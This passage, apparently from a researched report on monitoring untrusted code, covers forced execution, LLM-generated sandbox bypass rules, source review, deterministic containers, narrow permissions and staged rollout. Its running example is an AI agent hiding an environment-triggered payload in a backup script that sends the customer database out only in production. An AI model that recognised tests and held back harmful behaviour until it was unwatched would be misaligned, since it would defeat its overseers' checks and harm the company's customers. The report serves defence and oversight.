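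Evasion explains only part of the gap. According to Wang and colleagues, 59% of the malicious packages checked their environment or hid their payload in a function that an ordinary test does not call. Some of these checks may have had another purpose, since the most common one looked for software such as the messaging app Telegram, which malware might also steal from. Many samples were also old and relied on servers that were no longer available, so an ordinary sandbox would have failed on them even without evasion.

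Other PyFEX features were also more productive than forcing conditions. Calling otherwise uncalled functions increased the number of statements that ran by 47%. In the backup script, these functions would include the restore function. Recovering from crashes added about 93 statements on average in packages that would otherwise have crashed. Forcing conditions added about 20 in packages that used evasion, though these could be the statements that mattered.

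The 99.9% figure probably overstates PyFEX's performance slightly. The researchers checked the labels of the malicious packages that their own tool got wrong, and removed 112 that turned out to be harmless. The collection's maintainers agreed with these corrections, but nobody did the same check on the packages that the other tools got wrong.

A trial on new packages avoids this problem. For 90 days from August 2025, the researchers scanned 50,427 packages uploaded to PyPI. The system flagged 222, of which the researchers confirmed 212 as malicious. In eight of the ten false alarms, the language model produced a correct explanation of why the package was harmless but still labelled it malicious. The other two were security testing tools, whose example attacks ran only because PyFEX calls every function. The trial can't show what share of malicious packages the system caught, because nobody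 knows how many it missed. PyPI's security team removed some packages that the system had classified as harmless, including tools that check which Instagram accounts exist.

Forced execution takes about 75 seconds per package, less than the five-minute test of the backup script. It does not follow a Python program's calls into compiled code written in other languages, and it cannot decrypt a payload whose key is missing.

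### Rules written by a language model

Analysts can also get past an environment check by hand. They find the instruction that makes the malware stop, then write a rule that tells the sandbox to skip it. This takes expert time for every new check. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the rules.

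The ABLE system starts with a record of the instructions a program ran before it exited early. A language model reads the record, looks for the decision that led to the exit and writes a rule. The rule contains a byte pattern that identifies a place in the code and an action to take there, such as skipping an instruction or returning early from a function. A separate program corrects formatting mistakes in the rule, and the sandbox then runs the malware with the rule in place. If the rule fails, the model gets up to two more attempts, with a description of what went wrong.

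For example, the study's sample of StealC, a program that steals passwords and other data, compares the current date with an expiry date in 2023 and exits if that date has passed. A sandbox set to today's date therefore records nothing after the check. A rule that skips the check exposes the code that contacts the thieves' server.

The researchers tested 334 malware samples with four small language models and four styles of instruction, making 16 combinations. A combination succeeded on a sample if the rule matched, the program did not crash and the sandbox reported at least one new kind of behaviour. The best combination succeeded on 27.5% of the samples, and at least one of the 16 succeeded on 79.0%. All four models succeeded on only 25 samples, while exactly one model succeeded on 102, so using several models helped more than using the best one.

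Reaching 79.0% took 13,778 sandbox runs, about 41 per sample. With that many runs, some of the new behaviour may be ordinary variation. Sui and colleagues ran each sample at least four times without a rule, but compared later runs with only the most active of these. A single new behaviour can also be a small part of what a program hides. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and were far from the strongest available, so a better model might need fewer runs.

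A monitor that has the agent's source code can ask a language model for an input that satisfies the branch's condition, such as a date or a set of customer records. This is easier for the model than writing a rule that skips an instruction. If the model finds such an input, the branch runs in a state that could occur in production, so the result is not an artefact of forcing the branch.

### Reading the source before running it

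All of these methods are meant to make the payload run. A monitor that reads the source first can flag code whose behaviour depends on the environment, even if it never sees what the payload does.

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a PyPI package, *ethereim*, that checked during installation whether the computer ran Windows. If it did, the package decrypted a block of text and ran the result as code, which downloaded more code from the internet. A Linux sandbox would have recorded an ordinary installation, but anyone who read the file could see that the package ran hidden code only on Windows, and could reject it for that reason.

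CHASE is a team of language-model agents that reviews packages. One agent plans the investigation, another decodes hidden text and runs suspicious fragments in a sandbox, and a third looks up web addresses. It caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages and raised false alarms on 0.08% of 2,500 harmless ones, with a median time of 4.5 minutes. It reads only the files that run when somebody installs or loads a package, so it would miss a payload in a separate file that runs later.

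If 100 of 100,000 submissions were malicious, these rates would mean about 98 correct alarms and 80 false ones, far fewer false alarms than a monitor would get by flagging every known evasion technique. The estimate is rough because the 0.08% false-alarm rate reflects only two wrongly flagged packages. People had also already recognised the malicious packages in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would catch a capable agent that hides one plain condition in otherwise useful code.

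The monitor can list everything the backup script reads from its surroundings and trace what each value affects. The date should affect the archive's name and which old archives the script deletes. The number of processors might reasonably affect how many files it compresses at once. If either value affects where the archive goes, the task does not explain why.

When the monitor finds a dependence that the task doesn't explain, asking the agent to remove it is usually better than asking for an explanation. An agent that wants to cause harm can write a convincing explanation as easily as an honest agent can, whereas an honest agent loses little by removing a condition it doesn't need. If the dependence comes back in another form, that is also evidence about the agent's intent.

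Reading the code first also shortens the later tests. The monitor can force the three or four conditions that affect deletions and uploads, and vary the inputs they depend on, without exploring every condition in the program.

### Programs that no procedure can judge

No checker can be right about every program. Suppose a company had one that could always determine whether a program would ever upload the customer database to an outside address. Take any program *P*, and write a script that runs *P* with no access to the network or the data, and makes the upload only after *P* finishes. The checker could then determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

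Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It applies whether an analyst reads the code or runs it. The theorem is about computers with unlimited memory, but a real computer has too many possible states to check in practice.

The theorem rules out only a checker that is always right and always gives an answer. A monitor may instead report that it cannot tell and refuse the program. Most scripts that back up a database can be simple enough to judge, and a company can require them to be. However, the monitor will sometimes refuse harmless code, and a large, old program may be impossible to simplify enough.

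In practice, behaviour can also depend on the environment without any condition in the code. A script might use the date to pick an upload address from a table, or calculate the address from the machine's name. The same lines run every time, so forced execution has no branch to force. The Opus program that slowed down when it needed more copies of a routine had no branch for that case either.

Comparing runs can still reveal such a dependence if the monitor happens to vary the right value by enough. Moser and colleagues' labels are a more direct way to look for it. Their tool used the labels only to find branches, but a monitor can follow a label from the clock to any other place, including the upload address. Some labels will lead there for legitimate reasons. For example, if the storage service requires the current time in each request, the monitor has to distinguish the part of the request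 that carries the time from the part that determines who receives the data.

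## Removing the difference between test and production

A monitor that searches code for hidden conditions depends on finding all of them. The company can rely less on that search by changing the machines on which it tests and runs the code. It can withhold facts that would let the code distinguish test from production, enforce the same permissions in both, move the test closer to the real systems, or treat the first weeks in production as part of the test.

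### Withholding inputs the code does not need

A program is noninterfering if its output does not depend on inputs that it should not use. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982, in work on keeping one group of computer users from affecting what another group sees. Let *x* be the inputs that the task requires, *z* everything else the program could read, and *f*(*x*, *z*) its output. The program is noninterfering if

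*f*(*x*, *z*) = *f*(*x*, *z*′)

for every *x* and every pair of values *z* and *z*′.

For the backup script, *x* contains the database, the list of stored archives and today's date. The machine's name, memory and browsing history are part of *z*. If the script is noninterfering, a test and a production run with the same *x* produce the same output, even if *z* differs. The total variation bound then depends only on how the declared inputs differ between test and production.

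Even with noninterference, the script could still contain a harmful payload that starts on a certain date, because it needs the date to decide which archives are old. But the monitor now has three inputs to vary instead of an endless list of possible cues in *z*.

Proving noninterference from the code means tracing where every value goes, which is hard for large programs. Withholding *z* is simpler, because a program that cannot read the machine's name cannot react to it, however well the author hid the condition.

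### Deterministic containers

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) describes DetTrace, which withholds almost everything from a program except its starting files. DetTrace intercepts the program's system calls and replaces any reply that could vary between runs. When the program requests the time, it gets a number based on how many times it has already done so. Random numbers come from a generator with a fixed starting value, folder listings are sorted by name, and every machine appears to have one processor and the same version of Linux. DetTrace also runs the program's threads one at a time in a fixed order, so code cannot build its own clock by racing two threads against each other.

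The researchers tested DetTrace by building packages from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. They built each package twice, changed the time, time zone, number of processors, home folder and other settings in between, and compared the results bit by bit. This is close to a direct test of noninterference for those settings. Without DetTrace, only 24.1% of 15,761 packages were identical, even after they removed timestamps from the files. With DetTrace, 12,130 packages (77%) finished building, and all of them were identical.

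They also built 1,000 of these packages on a second machine with a different processor and a newer version of Linux. The two machines reported different sizes for folders with the same contents, a leak the researchers had not expected. After they fixed it, all the results matched.

Package builds took 3.49 times as long on average under DetTrace, because they make many system calls. One genetics program that mostly calculates ran less than 2% slower. Programs that rely on many threads slow down the most, and training one small neural network took 17 times as long as it did on 16 processor cores without DetTrace.

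Meta (2022) released an open-source successor, Hermit, which runs more than 90% of the test programs Meta's engineers have tried. It guarantees identical runs for programs that do not use an outside network. It also lets an engineer choose the starting value for random numbers or the order in which threads run. A monitor could use Hermit to compare runs without having to subtract ordinary variation, as Disarm did, because any difference between two runs would come from something the monitor had changed.

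DetTrace is not designed for hostile programs. Some processors have instructions whose results depend on chance events such as interrupts, and DetTrace cannot intercept them. It reports that the processor lacks these instructions, so a well-behaved program will not use them, but a hostile one can run them anyway. A monitor can reduce this risk for scripts by refusing any submission that contains machine code.

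A deterministic container also has to run in both test and production. If the company uses it only for the test, the strange clock and single processor give the script two more ways to recognize the test, and the script gets a real clock in production.

### Checking that the declared inputs match

The company also needs to confirm that the sandbox has the intended settings. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this in the sandboxes where it grades AI-written code during training. Before each grading, a small program inside the sandbox checks network access, processor and memory limits, the user account, the time zone and several other settings against a declared list. The program does not check settings that are missing from the list.

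The starting files are an input too. Sandman can reuse a sandbox for several gradings, but the standard Git commands for undoing changes restore only the project's own files. Sandman therefore records installed packages, home folders and running processes at the start, and either restores them afterwards or deletes the sandbox. In its training runs, Amazon also identified each sandbox image by a hash of its contents, because a name such as "latest" can refer to a different image the next day.

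### Programs that need a clock or a network

Of the packages DetTrace could not build because they used something it does not support, 876 were Java packages whose threads wait by repeatedly checking a value, and 302 used network connections. Many useful programs have similar needs. A web server's replies depend on who asks and when, and a program that creates encryption keys needs unpredictable random numbers. DetTrace can pass on real random numbers and record them, which allows an exact repeat later but does not show in advance what the program will do with the next ones.

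The backup script needs the real date, which DetTrace's artificial clock does not provide. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) proposes a rule for simulated agents that would help here. Code may not read the system clock or generate its own random numbers, and must request the time and random numbers through an interface. The monitor would supply the date through that interface during the test, and the company's scheduler would supply the real date in production. The script would have no other clock to check the date against.

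The script also needs the network, but the company can move that part into a separate program. The agent's code runs in a deterministic container with no network. It takes the database and the date and produces an archive and a list of old archives to delete. A short program written by the company's staff then uploads the archive to the fixed address and refuses to delete anything less than 30 days old. The agent's code can still produce a bad archive, but it cannot send it anywhere itself.

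Some jobs need only one run. If the company asks for a report or a converted data file, it can run the code in the sandbox on the real input, inspect the result and use it. The code never runs in production, so a difference between the two environments does not matter. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock supports this by capturing a program's changes to files, so that the company can inspect them before applying or discarding them. If the output is itself a program, the monitor has to test that program as well.

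### Permissions that stay in force

A sandbox usually blocks many actions that production allows. When a script moves to production, it may gain open network access and a working password just as the monitor stops watching it closely. The company can enforce the same permissions in production as in the test. In the earlier example, 24 of the 9,924 programs with a clean result were harmful. Keeping the permissions fixed does not change that number, but it limits what the harmful programs can do.

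The backup script has to read the database, write to one storage account and delete old archives. The company can give it a database login that cannot change anything and block every network address except the storage service's. The hidden upload then fails, unless the attacker has an account with the same storage service. Wang and Zheng warn about this problem with lists of permitted addresses, so Sandlock can also restrict web requests by type, host and path, which would let the script write only to the company's folder. Sandlock has to decrypt encrypted requests to check them, so the script must accept its certificate. Sandlock also looks up the permitted names only once, at the start, so an attacker cannot redirect a name to another machine later.

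The company can also take away the script's permission to delete or overwrite archives and have the storage service remove them after 30 days. The deletion branch then can't destroy any archives, whether or not the test ever reached it. The script could still write archives that nobody can restore. No permission prevents that, so the company has to check by restoring one from time to time.

Enforcing restrictions can add little overhead. Sandlock adds about five milliseconds when a program starts and caused no measurable slowdown in a busy database. Choosing the right permissions is harder, because harmless programs sometimes need more than their developers expect. When Yan and colleagues tested the official solutions to 500 programming tasks under different conditions, 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox refused outgoing connections. If the same restriction applies in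 production, at least the failure appears during the test, when it is easy to fix.

Production should also use the same sandbox product as the test. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 operating-system features that attackers have used to gain control of a machine or break out of a container. Code could reach five of them in gVisor and 11 in an ordinary container. If a company tests code in gVisor and then deploys it in an ordinary container, the approved code can reach several more of these features than it could in the test. An attack that failed in the test because it needed one of them might then work.

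Some programs need more permissions at the start than later. An installer has to download packages, for example, but the installed software may not need the network. Sandlock can withdraw network access when the installation ends. The company should withdraw it at the same point in the test and in production, or the code's permissions will again differ between the two.

### Testing on real systems

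The company can also bring the test closer to production. Each step removes cues but gives the test more to damage.

| Where the code runs | What it can still use to recognise the test | What the test can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with made-up data | Missing history, invented customers, fake passwords, no real traffic | Very little, if the isolation holds |
| Copy of production | Machine names, missing live traffic, passwords that outside services refuse | Privacy, if the copied data gets out |
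| Production, reading only | Refused or imitated changes | Privacy, and the speed of the live system |
| Production, full access | Almost nothing, apart from the date and any visible monitoring | Anything the code has permission to change |

A copy of production has the same software, settings and data as the original. It exposes code that is triggered by one customer number, because that customer is in the copied database. But if the company also copies the real passwords, code in the copy can use them on the live systems, so testing in the copy no longer protects those systems.

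Running the backup script with read-only access to the live database is a strong test. The script reads real customer records and uploads its archive to a separate account that the company controls, while the monitor blocks and records every other connection. If the script attempts the hidden upload, the record includes the address it tried to reach. If production blocks the same connections, the script cannot use the blocking to recognise the test.

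Even reading can cause problems in some systems. A program that reads from a message queue may remove the messages, and a large query can slow the database down for customers. The code could also leak the data it reads if the network block fails. Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes they checked with a "no outgoing traffic" label could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. Sandman now refuses the label unless it has installed the block. A company should try to connect out of its own sandbox before putting real data inside.

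Traffic into the sandboxes also has to be blocked. In an earlier version of Sandman, an unrelated program on the same cluster of machines could send commands to the sandboxes. Submitted code with the same access could change the files in another sandbox and alter a test result.

Only full access lets code make real changes and observe their consequences, but it also lets the code do real damage. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) puts reading and inspection at the lowest level of access, and editing and testing in an isolated workspace at the next. It reserves full access for actions such as using passwords, publishing software and deleting files, which a person must approve. Tests can be divided the same way, since most of a script's behaviour can be observed at the two lower levels, leaving a few actions for a person to watch.

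### Recorded and mirrored traffic

A test on a copy of production lacks the requests that real users send. The company can record these requests and replay them in the copy, or mirror them by sending each live request to the copy as well and discarding the copy's reply. Either method tests the code on the kinds of inputs it will get in production, so the tester does not have to guess what triggers a payload. If one request in 10,000 triggers it, a day with a million requests contains about 100 that do.

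Replay becomes less accurate as the program writes data. Suppose a customer places an order and cancels it a minute later. If the live system and the copy give the order different numbers, the recorded cancellation refers to an order that the copy does not have. The data in the two systems then differs more and more, and the resulting errors look much like suspicious behaviour. Replay works best for programs that mostly read, or for short stretches that start from a fresh copy of the data.

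Recorded traffic also contains passwords and login tokens. The submitted code can steal them if the company leaves them in, but if the company replaces them, the code may detect that they no longer work. Many of the original tokens expire within hours anyway.

The copy also cannot contact outside services freely, since a mirrored order would charge the customer's card twice. Testers replace these services with stand-ins. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of the risks AI agents create while they work, routes mail, messages and web services to stand-ins that record each request and its effects. Its containers can still reach the open internet, so the stand-ins record only what the agent sends to them. This is acceptable for agents that follow their instructions, but a monitor checking untrusted code would have to block that access.

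A stand-in for a real service also has to vary as the service does. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), real websites deliberately show different versions to different visitors, limit how many requests each one may send and try to keep automated programs out. A recording captures one version from one day. Identical responses to repeated requests may therefore give code a new cue that it is in a sandbox.

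File changes are much easier to imitate. When a program under Sandlock writes to a file and reads it back, it gets the new version while the original stays unchanged, so the company can test a script on its real files.

### Releasing code in stages

Some conditions occur only in production, so the company can treat the release as a further test. It installs the code on a few machines, keeps recording the code's behavior, and moves to more machines only if nothing suspicious happens. Otherwise, it rolls back to the previous version.

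Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and a payload has a one in 1,000 chance of starting on each machine each day. If the company installs the code everywhere at once, the payload starts on about ten machines on the first day. If it begins with 100 machines for a week, the chance of seeing the payload at least once is

1 − 0.999<sup>700</sup> ≈ 50%.

A second week on 1,000 machines raises the chance for that week to 99.9%. If the company notices the first incident immediately, the damage is limited to one or a few machines.

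A two-week staged release will miss a payload that waits 30 days. A sandbox with its clock moved forward is a better test for that kind of delay, while a staged release is better at finding triggers that need real users or traffic. Neither is likely to reveal a payload meant for one particular machine until the code reaches that machine.

Companies prefer to start a staged rollout on machines they can do without, such as those of their own technical staff. Code can recognise these machines by their names or users and delay any harmful behaviour until the next stage. Choosing the first machines at random removes that cue but puts some important machines at risk from the first day.

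Recording during the release works much better with narrow permissions. SANDWORM_MODE was hard to detect in production because it behaved much like ordinary developer tools, but a backup script that is allowed to contact only one address triggers a clear alarm as soon as it tries another. The company should keep these records for longer than a payload is likely to stay dormant. Yan and colleagues closed the route that let other programs command Amazon's sandboxes, but had no log of requests to show whether anyone had used it before.

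### Harm that rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old code, but many effects of the new code remain. It cannot reverse a payment, recall an email or retrieve a customer database that has left the company. The company can replace stolen passwords, but only if it knows which ones the code read. A worm like SANDWORM_MODE may already have published infected packages from a developer's account, and restoring the developer's machine does not help the people who installed them.

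Sometimes a rollback never reaches the affected computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update with an unintentional error to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

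Staged release also works only if the harm is spread across machines. The company in the backup example has one customer database, so the first night in production exposes all of it. The company could start with a less sensitive database, but a payload that activates only on the customer database would stay hidden. Because even one successful upload is too many, the company has to rely on permissions to prevent this kind of harm.

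### Making production look like a sandbox

Defenders can also make ordinary computers look like sandboxes, which may protect them from malware that stays inactive when it detects signs of a sandbox.

Chen, Andersen and colleagues tested the idea in 2008 in *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*. They made Windows report false signs of virtual machines and debuggers, then ran malware with and without these signs. Of 6,205 samples, 656 (about 11%) did less harm when the signs were present. A real virtual machine or debugger had reduced the harmful behaviour of 2,625 samples, so a few simple imitations had a quarter of the effect.

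IBM researchers extended the approach in *Scarecrow* (2020). A related IBM patent, *Deactivating evasive malware* by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), describes installing imitations of a sandbox's resources on an ordinary computer. *Scarecrow* reports that the system deactivated 89.56% of evasive malware samples, as well as variants of the ransomware WannaCry and Locky, with little or no effect on common software. The percentage covers only evasive malware, not all attacks.

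Removing the difference between test and production worked well against the WannaCry worm. Before attacking, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. This was probably a check for sandboxes that answer every request. After the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address in May 2017, the worm got an answer on most infected computers, as it would have in such a sandbox, and stopped.

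Installing *Scarecrow* in analysis sandboxes as well as on ordinary computers left existing detection techniques unable to tell the two apart. Malware that stays inactive when it detects the false signs of a sandbox harms neither kind of machine, but if it ignores those signs, it reveals itself in the sandbox.

Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evasive Windows Malware*, got a similar result by changing eight Windows functions. Fourteen of 18 malware samples stopped immediately, two behaved as before, and two crashed with or without the changes. But the 14 samples fell into three groups that shared much of their code, so the method may have defeated only a few different checks. One change always put the mouse pointer in the corner of the screen, which could confuse programs that open a menu at the pointer. They had not yet measured such side effects, though they found little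 slowdown in four ordinary programs. They expect the list of false signs to need constant updates.

Malware can respond by waiting for something that a real computer has and a sandbox lacks. *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features* (2022) mentions malware that stays inactive until someone clicks the mouse, answers a dialog box or scrolls to the second page of a document. A company cannot hide this activity, because its staff have to use their computers.

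Malware can also look for mistakes in the imitation. Chen and colleagues changed a Windows function to report a debugger but left the matching value in memory unchanged, so a program that read both could detect the trick. They argue that such a contradiction is a sign of a well-guarded machine, which cautious malware should avoid. This is persuasive for malware with millions of other possible victims, but an agent that wants to harm one company can't choose another target.

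Disguising a machine as another kind of system can trigger a payload. SANDWORM_MODE skipped its delay on build systems, so it would have immediately launched its full attack on a developer's machine disguised as a build system.

Planting false signs of a sandbox in production also leaves the payload in the code, where it can start as soon as somebody removes the signs. An agent that works inside the company might read the settings that install them and ignore them from the start. The company is better off running production in the same sandbox product as the test, with the same settings and permissions. The signs of a sandbox in production are then genuine, and the code can no longer use them to distinguish production from the test.
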